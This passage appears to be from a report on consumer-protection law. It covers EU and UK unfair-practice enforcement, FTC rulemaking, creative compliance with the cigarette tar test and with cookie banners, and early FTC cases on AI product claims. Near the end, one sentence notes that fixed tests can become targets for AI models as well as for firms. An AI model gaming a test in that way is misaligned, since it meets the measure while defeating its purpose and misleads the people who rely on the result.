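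Sweeps also do not measure harm. An official who finds a false countdown clock does not know how many people bought something because of it. This matters only for practices that are not on the list of those banned outright. Sweeps are therefore most useful for finding breaches of specific rules and choosing which traders to investigate.

### Direct enforcement in the United Kingdom

The UK adopted the directive through regulations in 2008 and replaced them after leaving the EU. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Unfair commercial practices guidance* explains that the new provisions apply to practices from April 6, 2025, and keep much of the earlier law. The CMA can now decide that a trader has broken consumer law and impose a fine without first going to court.

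The UK has its own list of 32 banned practices, including one on fake reviews. British law is also stricter on prices, as Business Companion's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025) explains. Leaving material information out of an offer is unlawful even if the omission is unlikely to affect a decision. This covers drip pricing, where a seller adds unavoidable charges as the customer moves toward payment. Under the EU directive, an authority must show that the omission is likely to affect a decision.

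Ashurst's *Mind the nudge* reports that the CMA has concentrated on online prices and on claims that a product is scarce or an offer is about to end. In a case about optional extras in online orders, the CMA fined the retailer Marks Electrical and required refunds of about £600,000. Mondaq's *You didn't tick it, you shouldn't pay it* reports that the company received a 40 percent discount on the fine because it stopped the practice immediately, admitted the breach, settled early and agreed not to appeal. The motoring organization the AA had received the same discount.

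The discount gives British companies a strong reason to settle, just as low costs give companies a reason to sign consent orders with the FTC. Unlike a company that signs a consent order, a British company that takes the discount admits breaking the law. If most companies accept the discount, courts will have few chances to rule on whether the CMA is interpreting the new law correctly.

### Guidelines on manipulative AI

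The Commission has issued similar guidance on a newer open standard in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The guidelines explain these terms and, like the UCPD guidance, do not bind courts.

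The main difference is that national authorities had already dealt with some paid bloggers when Commission staff wrote about them in 2009. The Commission issued the AI guidelines around the time the prohibition began to apply, so it had no decisions under Article 5 to draw on. Its examples are predictions, possibly good ones, of how authorities and courts will apply the article.

The UCPD may also remain more useful than the AI Act against many commercial designs. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* (2024) finds the UCPD more helpful against techniques that capture users' attention and make using a service a habit. One likely reason is that Article 5 of the AI Act requires significant harm, while a distorted consumer decision can be enough under the UCPD.

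### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Act would keep the general clause, the two tests and the existing list, but as a regulation, which applies in every member state without a national version. It would also add rules on dark patterns, influencers, addictive design and other digital practices.

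Much of this comes from earlier guidance and case law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of interpretations that would become part of the law. A decision to keep using a service would count as a transactional decision, and consumers could be vulnerable because of their personal circumstances as well as their age or a disability.

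A new part of the list would ban specific interface designs. A leaked draft contained ten, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add or change entries in this part by itself through a delegated act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) expects a dispute over this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole list, since new unfair practices also appear offline.

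*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies had argued during the public consultation that existing law already covered these harms. They have a point, since the Commission wrote in 2021 that the UCPD applies to dark patterns. But the general tests require an authority to prove the effect of each design separately. The Irish consumer authority, the CCPC, asked for bans on specific tactics partly to make enforcement easier. One ban on a design that thousands of shops use could avoid a great deal of repeated argument.

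The proposal would also let the Commission itself investigate certain infringements that affect much of the EU and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. This requires a regulation because the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly. The Commission would then interpret, enforce and partly update the same law, a combination of powers closer to the FTC's.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can both change the Commission's proposal. Until they adopt a final text, the UCPD and the 2021 guidance continue to apply. Under the current draft, companies would have 12 months after the regulation enters into force to redesign their websites and apps.

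## 1975 to 2026: Turning recurring deceptions into FTC trade regulation rules

In the EU, the legislature decides which practices are always banned, but the FTC can write such bans itself. When it keeps seeing the same deception, it can issue a trade regulation rule against it, and anyone who knowingly breaks the rule can face civil penalties even for a first violation. Congress requires the FTC to follow a long procedure to issue these rules, and by December 2026 courts had struck down two of the five main rules on deceptive selling that the FTC had adopted since 2023.

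### The Magnuson-Moss procedure

The FTC issued some rules before 1975, but companies disputed its power to do so. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed the power and required the FTC to "define with specificity" the practices it prohibits. Congress tightened the procedure in 1980 and 1994. The Eighth Circuit's *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) describes the current steps:

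1. The FTC publishes an advance notice that describes the problem, its objectives and possible alternatives.
2. It publishes the text of the proposed rule with its reasons. It must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent.
3. It issues a preliminary regulatory analysis, which compares the costs and benefits of the proposal with those of the alternatives. An amendment to an existing rule needs this only if its effect on the economy would be at least $100 million a year.
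4. It takes written comments and gives interested parties the opportunity for an informal hearing.
5. It publishes the final rule with a final analysis, which must respond to comments on the preliminary one.
6. Opponents can ask a federal appeals court to set the rule aside.

The advance notice and the two analyses date from 1980, when Congress was reacting to a proposal on children's advertising.

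### "National Nanny"

In 1978 FTC staff proposed banning television advertising aimed at children too young to understand its purpose. They also wanted to stop advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most harmful to their teeth. The staff relied largely on unfairness, so the ban could cover an advertisement that contained no false statement. The FTC's chairman at the time was Michael Pertschuk, who later dissented from the deception letter.

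In reaction, the Washington Post called the FTC the "National Nanny", and Congress at one point let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it for several days. Beales recounts that Congress also barred the FTC from basing new advertising rules on unfairness, and did not reauthorize the agency for fourteen years. In 1981 the FTC dropped the proposal and unanimously rejected another, which would have limited advertisements for non-prescription drugs to the exact terms required on their labels.

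The dispute had mostly been about unfairness, but the new procedural steps also applied to rules against deception. The FTC still completed a few rules, including a 1984 ban on loan contracts in which borrowers gave up the right to defend themselves in court. It also considered banning clauses that made borrowers pay the lender's legal fees, but concluded that the ban's costs would outweigh its benefits. After that it adopted few new rules under this procedure and mostly brought individual cases. According to the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)*, the agency has repealed more than 40 rules and guides since it began regular reviews in 1992.

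### AMG Capital and the loss of refunds

The FTC could manage without new rules because it had another way to get money back for consumers. It sued in federal court under a provision that allows a "permanent injunction", and judges ordered refunds as part of the injunction.

The Supreme Court ended this practice unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The case concerned payday loans whose paperwork suggested that a person borrowing $300 would repay $390. Less prominent terms let the lender keep renewing the loan, so the borrower could end up paying $975. A lower court had ordered the lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The Court held that the provision lets a court stop unlawful conduct but not order refunds.

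Without a rule, the FTC now generally needs two proceedings to win refunds from a company that refuses to settle. It must first obtain a final administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the company has broken a trade regulation rule, the FTC can go directly to court for refunds and civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. Some statutes, such as the online subscription law the FTC used against Amazon, also allow this, but only for the practices they cover.

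### Five rules

Each of the new rules took up a practice that the FTC already knew from complaints and earlier cases.

| Rule | Recurring practice | Main provisions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales (2023) | Dealers advertise a low price, then add hidden fees or switch the offer | Dealers had to state the full price, get consent for every charge and stop selling add-ons of no benefit | The Fifth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |
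| Impersonation (2024) | Scammers pretend to be the tax office or a well-known company | Nobody may pose as a government agency or business, or falsely claim a connection with one | In force |
| Reviews and testimonials (2024) | Sellers invent or buy reviews | Businesses may not create, sell or buy fake reviews, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative | In force |
| Subscription cancellation (2024) | Sellers enroll people without clear consent and make it hard to leave | Canceling had to be at least as easy as signing up | The Eighth Circuit struck it down in July 2025; the FTC started again in March 2026 |
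| Fees (2025) | Hotels and ticket sellers add mandatory charges late in the purchase | An advertised price must include mandatory charges, apart from a few such as taxes | In force for live-event tickets and short-term lodging |

The impersonation rule passed fairly easily because few legitimate companies need to pretend to be a government agency. The FTC published the advance notice in December 2021 and the proposed text in September 2022, held a hearing in May 2023, and adopted the rule by a 3-0 vote. In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases under it and had 13 websites that impersonated the FTC taken down.

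The FTC first proposed a fees rule for nearly the whole economy, then limited it to two industries. It later began asking about other industries one at a time, with the *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Rental Housing Fee Practices* (2026) in March and the *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services* (2026) in April. This is slower, but makes it easier to show that a practice is prevalent in the industry the rule covers.

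### Buying fake reviews, before and after

Suppose a company that sells phone chargers pays a broker for 200 five-star reviews by people who have never used its product. Buying such reviews was already deceptive under Section 5 before the rule. In 2019, for example, the FTC settled with Cure Encapsulations, a supplement seller it had accused of paying a website for fake Amazon reviews. The rule mainly changes what the FTC can do about a first violation.

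| Question | Section 5 alone | With the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What must the FTC prove? | The reviews were likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that mattered to them | The seller bought reviews that it knew or should have known were materially false about the reviewer's existence, use of the product or experience |
| Does the seller's knowledge matter? | Not for an order to stop | Yes, and for penalties the FTC must also show that the seller knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that the conduct was prohibited |
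| What follows a first violation? | An order to stop; refunds usually require a second proceeding | Refunds and civil penalties in a single lawsuit |
| What remains outside? | Little, because the standard is general | Practices the text does not name, such as inviting only satisfied customers to post reviews |

If a court treated each review as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 200 reviews would be about $10.6 million. The court would probably order much less, because it must consider factors such as the seller's ability to pay. But even a small fraction of that sum could exceed what a small company earns from fake reviews.

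The rule is harder for the FTC to enforce in one respect, because the agency has to show that the seller at least should have known the broker's reviewers weren't real customers. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC could order a seller to stop even if the seller honestly believed they were.

The rule does not cover "review hijacking", in which a seller moves the reviews of one product to a substantially different one. The FTC had proposed banning the practice but left the ban out of the final text. A seller that attaches 200 genuine reviews of an old charger to a new one may mislead as many buyers as one that buys 200 reviews. The FTC can still bring a case against review hijacking under Section 5, but it cannot obtain penalties for a first violation. Early enforcement of the rule has been cautious. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

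### How the subscription rule failed

The subscription rule would have replaced a 1973 rule that covers only subscriptions like those of book-of-the-month clubs, where the club announces its next selection, then sends it and charges for it unless the customer declines. The 1973 rule does not cover free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, or magazine subscriptions that renew automatically.

The FTC published its advance notice in 2019 and received only 17 comments. In April 2023 it proposed a rule for all such plans in all media. It estimated that the rule's economic effect would be less than $100 million a year, because most sellers already had some way to disclose terms and let customers cancel. It therefore did not prepare a preliminary regulatory analysis.

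An administrative law judge heard evidence on the costs in early 2024. The FTC had estimated that 106,000 businesses offered these plans, so an average cost of $943 per business would bring the total to the $100 million threshold. The judge calculated that, even at the lowest estimated rates, the total would pass that threshold unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help, a figure she considered "clearly unrealistically low". She also noted that the FTC's position was contradictory, because the widespread abuses it described could not exist if almost every seller already complied.

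The FTC accepted her finding but went straight to the final rule, which it adopted by a vote of 3-2. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak accused the majority of a "race to cross the finish line". The Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule on July 8, 2025, six days before companies would have had to comply.

The FTC argued that the missing document made no difference, because its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The judges answered that, without it, companies had lost the chance to propose cheaper alternatives and comment on the FTC's analysis of them. The hearing had covered the proposal's costs but not the costs and benefits of alternatives. The judges also feared that an agency could avoid scrutiny by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

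By law, courts may not review the quality of such an analysis, but they may set aside a rule if the FTC "failed entirely" to prepare one. Oddly, even a poor preliminary analysis would therefore have removed this objection. But it would also have given companies something to criticize before the FTC made its decision, and the FTC could have published one after the judge's finding and reopened the comment period.

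The Fifth Circuit struck down the car sales rule for a similar reason. The FTC had skipped the advance notice, relying on a law that simplifies making rules for car dealers. The court held that the rule depended on the Magnuson-Moss power, which required the notice. The dealers had taken every opportunity to comment on the proposal, but the court thought an earlier notice could have led them to participate sooner and more extensively. Neither court decided whether the rule it struck down was a good way to prevent deception.

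### Specific rules and general ones

The Eighth Circuit also commented on the subscription rule's content without ruling on it. In its view, the FTC had tried to bring Section 5's general standards into a procedure Congress had reserved for specific practices.

The problem was a provision that banned misrepresenting "any material fact" in selling a subscription. Suppose two gyms falsely advertise a heated pool, one selling memberships that renew automatically and the other selling day passes. Under the rule, the first gym would have faced civil penalties for the lie about the pool, even though the lie had nothing to do with renewals, while the second would have faced only an ordinary Section 5 case. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) describes the objection that this would "dramatically enlarge" the FTC's power to seek penalties.

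The objection is persuasive for that provision, which gave sellers no more guidance than Section 5 did on what counts as a misrepresentation and mainly increased the penalties for making one. The cancellation requirement gave sellers more guidance. A company can compare the number of steps needed to join with the number needed to leave, though it might still have to argue about whether a phone call is harder than a web form.

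### What codification costs and gains

A rule covers every company in a market from the same date. When the FTC instead gets a consent order against one company, that company's competitors can keep using the same sales trick until the FTC acts against them too. The FTC made a related point in 2019, writing that the existing "patchwork" of laws treated different kinds of subscriptions inconsistently.

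A rule should also give clearer notice, but this depends on its wording. The Central Office of Reform and Efficiency petitioned the FTC to require proof of intent in the impersonation rule and to remove terms it considered vague, such as "implication." Removing "implication" would let a scammer escape the rule by using a government seal without claiming to be the government. The petition's request for examples of permitted conduct, like those in the FTC's guides, is more reasonable.

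Penalties deter companies with an address and assets in the United States much more than they deter the scammers behind many impersonation schemes. The privacy group EPIC argued that American penalties were unlikely to deter fraudsters abroad, whom the FTC usually cannot reach, and that companies that knowingly help them should be liable.

However, rules are hard to update. The binding text on subscriptions has described book clubs for more than fifty years, and the FTC formally restored it after the Eighth Circuit's decision. Rules are also expensive for companies. One industry group estimated that each major cable operator would have to spend $12 million to $25 million to comply with the new subscription rule. Holyoak warned that such a broad rule could lead companies to drop renewal plans that honest businesses and their customers like. The extra drafting work that Kaplow associates with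 rules can also recur. The FTC spent five years on the subscription rule and is now redoing much of that work.

The law on online subscriptions still applies, so the practical loss was smaller than it first seems. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that won the case, mentions settlements of $7.5 million and $60 million in *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) and says the FTC is already pursuing much the same conduct. But the law only requires a "simple" way to cancel, and the vacated rule would have told companies how simple it had to be.

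The agency's current leaders have been ambivalent about rules. According to Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025), the new Republican majority defended the subscription rule in court, although both Republican commissioners had voted against it. In its statement of priorities, the FTC says Congress created it to be "a cop on the beat", not to make the rules. But a few weeks after restoring the 1973 text, it asked the public about a new subscription rule. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the notice contains no draft text and asks whether a rule is necessary.

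### Platforms and impersonation scams

The impersonation rule covers a scammer who poses as a bank, but not the platform that sells the scammer an advertisement. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), published alongside the final rule, proposed covering the impersonation of individuals and making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation. The FTC had left supplier liability out of the final rule because it wanted further analysis. Legal Dive noted that the provision could affect AI companies and payment services. The FTC held a hearing on the extension in January 2025 but has apparently not adopted it.

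In September 2026 the FTC (2026) returned to the question more narrowly, asking for comments on whether to update the rule, or act in another way, against platforms whose advertising tools may help impersonation scams. These tools identify users likely to respond to an advertisement and show it to more people like them. If the advertisement is a scam, the tools may show it to the people most likely to fall for it. The FTC said this lets technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, told WSB-TV that companies such as Google and Meta were not doing enough.

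The proposal is hard to reconcile with the FTC's cancellation of the Rytr order nine months earlier, when the agency objected to holding a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do. A platform is more closely involved than Rytr was, because it earns money from advertisements and helps choose who sees them. But it may not know that a particular advertisement is false, so any rule would have to specify what a platform must check and when it should have known.

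The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content. The FTC argues in its notice that this protection does not cover recommending or promoting that content. TechFreedom's *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* replies that appeals courts have rejected this reading in all but one of their decisions on the question, and that publishing has always included recommending. TechFreedom opposes the proposal, but if most courts continue to read the law that way, the FTC could complete every step of the Magnuson-Moss procedure and still have a rule it cannot enforce against platforms.

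## 1966 to 2026: How firms adapt to itemized guidance

A firm that knows exactly what a regulator will check can sometimes pass the check without changing what its customers get. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this "creative compliance", which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They studied British accounting, where a company had to report its subsidiaries' debts. To keep debts off its accounts, its lawyers could set up a business that it controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. If the regulator rewrote the definition, the lawyers could look for another gap.

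### The smoking machine

On March 25, 1966, the FTC told the major cigarette makers that they could state the tar and nicotine content of their cigarettes' smoke without violating the law, though it did not require them to. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2008), the figures had to come from a test called the Cambridge Filter Method, and the advertisement could not suggest that the cigarette was less dangerous.

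In the test, a machine takes a two-second puff of 35 milliliters every minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. The FTC knew that people smoke differently, but it wanted a standard way to compare brands, and no test at the time could reproduce human smoking. Most public health officials believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer.

Between 1968 and 1997, the sales-weighted average tar yield of American cigarettes fell from 21.6 to 12.0 milligrams, and the average nicotine yield fell from 1.35 to 0.89 milligrams, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001).

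Manufacturers achieved much of this with filter ventilation, tiny holes in the filter that let in air to dilute the smoke. In 32 American brands that researchers tested, air from these holes made up 0 to 83 percent of each puff. The machine leaves the holes open, but a smoker's lips or fingers can cover them. Some manufacturers also lengthened the paper around the filter, which made the machine stop earlier, although a person could still smoke the tobacco under the paper.

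### How smokers made up the difference

Smokers addicted to nicotine tend to adjust their smoking until they get their usual dose, and they take in more tar as a result. Across 32 studies, people took an average puff of 43 milliliters and waited 34 seconds before the next one, compared with 58 seconds for the testing machine.

If air makes up *d* percent of a puff, a smoker can compensate by enlarging the puff by

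*d* / (100 − *d*).

A smoker needs a puff about 30 percent larger from a Marlboro Light, which has 23 percent air, so 45 milliliters delivers as much smoke as an undiluted puff of 35. With 40 percent air, the smoker needs 58 milliliters. With 83 percent, the smoker would need 206 milliliters, which is impractical, and so has to puff more often or cover the ventilation holes.

Experiments on covering the holes fit this pattern. Smokers of Carlton, the brand with 83 percent air, more than tripled their exposure to carbon monoxide when they covered the holes with their lips. Covering the holes of a Marlboro Light with fingers made no measurable difference. Smokers of the popular "light" brands therefore probably compensated mainly by taking larger and more frequent puffs.

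The manufacturers knew about this. A 1975 Philip Morris memo reported that people smoking Marlboro Lights took in as much smoke as they did from regular Marlboros. A 1984 British American Tobacco document reads, "Irrespective of the ethics involved, we should develop alternative designs", and explains that the designs should let smokers get much more from a cigarette if they want to.

The National Cancer Institute concluded that smokers who switched brands on their own appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine, and that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. Some studies had found less lung cancer among smokers of low-tar brands, possibly because those smokers cared more about their health and were more likely to quit later. Lung cancer risk among smokers was also higher in a large 1980s study than in a similar one from the early 1960s, although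 the later group smoked brands with much lower tar ratings. The ratings may have done real harm, because many people had switched to low-tar cigarettes instead of quitting.

### A bad measure and a late revision

The FTC withdrew its guidance on November 26, 2008, after 42 years. The test's failure explains only part of that delay.

The test was defensible in 1966. Tobacco researchers had chosen its settings in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size, so a lower reading could plausibly mean less smoke for the smoker. The test stopped being informative once manufacturers designed cigarettes that gave low readings on the machine but much higher doses to people. The FTC could not easily have foreseen this, and Commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote in 2008 that the companies had never shown the agency their decades-old research on compensation.

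But independent scientists had published similar findings long before 2008. In 1983 the New England Journal of Medicine published "Smokers of low-yield cigarettes do not consume less nicotine", by Neal Benowitz and colleagues. The FTC asked the National Cancer Institute in 1994 to hold a conference on the test, and proposed changes to the test in 1997. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing test, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. That review produced the 2001 report, and the FTC took another seven years to act on it.

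The FTC explained that it lacked the expertise to design a better test and that scientists had not agreed on one. This was a good reason not to adopt a new test, but the agency could still have stopped endorsing the old one, as it did in 2008 when it withdrew its guidance without a replacement. Withdrawing the guidance in 1983 would have been too late to prevent most of the redesign, since average tar had already fallen to 13.2 milligrams by 1981, but it would have removed the FTC's apparent approval from cigarette advertising 25 years sooner. In 2000 the agency was warning consumers not to trust the test's figures while advertisements still attributed them to the "FTC Method".

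The 1966 guidance never protected misleading claims about tar or health. In the 1980s the FTC used its general power against Barclay, a brand whose filter had plastic channels that smokers could easily crush or cover. Competitors complained that Barclay was rated at 1 milligram of tar but delivered far more, and the courts agreed that the standard test could not properly measure its tar. Cigarettes with ordinary ventilation holes had a milder form of the same problem, but the FTC kept accepting their test figures.

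When the FTC proposed withdrawing the guidance in July 2008, it noted that manufacturers had changed their cigarettes to make compensation easier. The four largest companies opposed the proposal, and some suggested adding disclaimers instead. Lorillard suggested "results may vary", which resembled the "results not typical" disclaimer that the FTC stopped accepting in testimonials a year later.

### Banners that ask for consent

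Website owners have adapted to European privacy law much faster. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Most sites that track visitors ask for consent in a banner. The law is about consent rather than deception, but many banners use dark patterns like those described in the European Commission's guidance on unfair practices.

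*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent banner software. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements that the researchers derived from European law. The researchers also tested eight designs on 40 people and found that removing the reject button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but an effect that large would give a site that earns money from tracking a strong reason to hide the button. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) found various designs on news sites that defeated the purpose of the GDPR. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that 297 of the 300 notices in a study of news sites used dark patterns.

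Courts and regulators then ruled against specific designs. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and compared their results with earlier studies (*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*).

| Design | Legal position | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options already selected | The CJEU ruled in 2019 that this is not valid consent | About 47 to 56 percent of banners in 2019 | 1.3 percent of banners on EU sites in 2024 |
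| Accept and reject buttons together on the first page | France's privacy regulator fined Google and Meta in December 2021 for making it harder to reject than to accept | 15 percent of banners on a group of German sites in 2021 | 48 percent on the same sites in 2022; 61 percent on EU sites in 2024 |
| Visitors must pay or accept tracking | Most regulators allow it if the price is fair | 0.7 percent of sites in the first study | 6.3 percent of EU sites in 2024 |
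| Accept button more eye-catching than the others | No uniform position | No comparable figure | 38 percent of otherwise compliant banners in 2024 |

The studies used different samples, so only the German figures for 2021 and 2022 cover the same sites. Still, preselected options became rare after the ruling, and reject buttons became much more common after the fines.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to follow individual sites over time. Of 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, 2.9 percent offered a reject option in 2018 and 30.7 percent in 2024. The researchers' software missed many banners and some reject buttons, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. In France, reject buttons spread quickly in the months after the fines. The researchers found no similar rise after the French regulator published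 its recommendation in January 2020, or after its grace period ended in March 2021. One of the researchers works for that regulator, which makes the finding about its own recommendation more credible.

Across 23 countries, however, the share of sites with a reject option correlated more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with its number of cases (0.42). Regulators in countries that care about privacy may issue both more guidance and more fines, so this does not show that guidance works better. The French pattern may have arisen because site owners learned from the recommendation what the regulator wanted, but did not believe it would act until it issued fines.

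### What replaced the banned designs

Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model to estimate how strongly each button attracts attention. They counted a banner as manipulative if the accept button scored at least 7 percent higher than the others. By this measure, 38 percent of the compliant banners were manipulative. Looking only for a highlighted accept button, as earlier studies mostly did, would have identified 27 percent. The model also detected differences in size and position, and reject options that appeared as plain links instead of buttons.

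European sites were about 48 percent more likely than others to use these techniques, and no site outside Europe demanded payment from visitors who refused tracking. The researchers regard this as evidence that operators of the sites most affected by the GDPR look hardest for legal ways around it. That is plausible, but the researchers had not measured eye-catching buttons earlier, so they could not show that operators introduced them to replace banned designs. They also measured how noticeable the buttons were but not how many people pressed them.

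These banners also may not all comply with the law. Nouwens and colleagues point out that the British regulator had already written that emphasizing "agree" over "reject" is not compliant. A site with a bright green accept button may therefore be breaking an unenforced rule rather than exploiting a gap.

Visitors are still better off than in 2019 because many more can now refuse with one click, even if the button is dull. Low-tar cigarettes gave smokers no comparable benefit. One likely reason is that regulators required a usable reject button, which users need, while the smoking machine measured only a substitute for what smokers inhaled.

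### Principles, examples and certainty

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that detailed rules can be less certain than general principles. He accepted that rules work well when conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, as with speed limits. But in complex, changing fields where firms can profit from avoiding the law, such as corporate tax, every rule gives their advisers a new boundary to work around. The legislature responds with exceptions and further rules, until nobody can predict how they all apply to a new scheme.

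Braithwaite's alternative was a binding principle backed by non-binding examples. If a scheme matches an approved example but violates the principle, the principle prevails. He also wanted regulators and firms to discuss cases regularly so that they would come to interpret the principle the same way.

Braithwaite drew partly on his research into nursing homes. Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, such as whether a home was homelike, and inspectors who rated the same home separately usually agreed. American inspectors had hundreds of specific requirements, too many to check on every visit, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. This is good evidence that more detail can make decisions less consistent. But nursing home inspectors meet the staff and see the residents. Most advertisers never speak to a regulator, so they would miss much of the discussion that Braithwaite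 considered necessary.

The case for detailed rules is that vague standards discourage honest firms and favor those with better lawyers. Suppose a small company expects to earn $30,000 from a truthful claim, but sees a 5 percent chance that a regulator will call it misleading and cost the company $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000, so the company drops the claim. A $25,000 legal opinion might reduce the risk to 1 percent, but the fee and the remaining expected loss would still total $35,000. A large competitor that expects to earn $300,000 from the same claim can buy the opinion and run the advertisement.

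The cigarette companies lost this kind of certainty in 2008. Lorillard asked whether it could still publish tar figures, and the FTC answered that it could if the claims were truthful, not misleading and adequately supported. Philip Morris predicted that companies would choose whichever test suited their own brands. Both companies had an obvious interest in keeping the old guidance, but an honest manufacturer would have had the same questions.

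Detailed rules also favor firms that can pay for advice, since creative compliance is expensive to design. Small firms benefit most from detail when the required step is easy, such as adding a reject button, and much less when the rules are a long list with gaps that only specialists can find.

### Defenses

The most common defense is to keep a general prohibition in force alongside the specific rules. On October 5, 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson sent warning letters to 24 large health care companies about their prices. According to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, he wrote that following the price rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) creates no safe harbor under the FTC Act.

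Since 2021, those rules have required hospitals to publish their standard charges in a machine-readable file, along with simpler price information for services that patients can compare (America's Essential Hospitals, *CMS, HHS demand that hospitals post prices or face penalties*). CMS revised them in November 2025 to make the published prices more meaningful and accurate, according to its *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025). Suppose a hospital publishes everything the rules require, then tells a patient that a knee operation costs $9,000 without mentioning the surgeon's separate $4,000 bill. Under the FTC's letters, the quote may still be deceptive because it leaves out a physician's fee.

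This defense means firms can rely less on specific rules. The FTC's fee rule does not cover car sales, but in March 2026 the agency warned 97 car dealers that their advertised prices must include all mandatory fees, according to Orrick's *FTC warns 97 auto retailers about engaging in deceptive pricing practices* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC warns auto dealers about pricing practices* (2026) says the FTC based the warnings on the FTC Act itself. A dealer who had read the fee rule could reasonably have thought that it did not apply to car prices.

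Regulators can also state that their examples are not a complete list. Guidance on cookie banners could say, "Refusing must be as easy as accepting. For example, put both buttons on the first page." A site that puts a tiny reject button in the corner of that page would follow the example but violate the principle. But firms will probably treat the examples as complete unless regulators sometimes act against designs that the examples don't mention.

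Tests on real consumers are harder to satisfy with a cosmetic change. Researchers estimated smokers' nicotine intake from blood samples and found little or no relationship to the machine's figures. A regulator could similarly show some visitors a site's own banner and others a neutral one. If 80 percent accept the first and 55 percent the second, the design is probably influencing them. But Grossman and colleagues warn that many banner experiments are small and that people often click "accept" out of habit. Any fixed test can also become a target, for AI models as well as for firms, so the regulator should choose the participants and vary the questions.

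Scheduled reviews are meant to catch these problems, but they can stall, as the review of the Green Guides has. An expiry date would put more pressure on everyone to act. The cigarette companies benefited from every year of delay, because the 1966 guidance stayed in force while scientists debated a replacement. If it had expired every ten years, the companies would have had to persuade the FTC to renew it.

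The drawback is that honest firms could lose their protection merely because the agency was busy. A transition period would help. In 2008 the FTC gave companies until January 1, 2009, to stop relying on the old guidance, and until March 1 for packaging and some advertisements already in circulation. Most of the manufacturers had asked for at least a year.

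## 2024 to 2026: The FTC applies the deception standard to AI products and model outputs

A general prohibition also covers products that did not exist when Congress wrote it. The FTC needed no new law for its first cases about AI tools, because a company needs evidence for claims about its software just as it does for claims about windows or fruit juice. In 2026 the agency proposed going further and treating some choices developers make in training a model as possible deception.

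### Claims about what AI can do

The FTC settled four such cases with orders dated from November 2024 to August 2025.

| Company | What it claimed | What was missing, according to the FTC | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Its AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Support for either claim; the scanners missed some weapons and reacted to ordinary school supplies | Stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts |
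| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition software is highly accurate and free of racial and gender bias | Tests showing that it works equally well for different groups | Test the software properly before making claims about accuracy or bias |
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot can replace a lawyer | Tests comparing its work with a human lawyer's | Warn past subscribers about its limits and have evidence before claiming to match a professional |
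| Workado | Its detector reliably identifies text written by AI | Evidence for text in general; the underlying model was built for academic writing | Have reliable evidence for accuracy claims and tell customers about the settlement |

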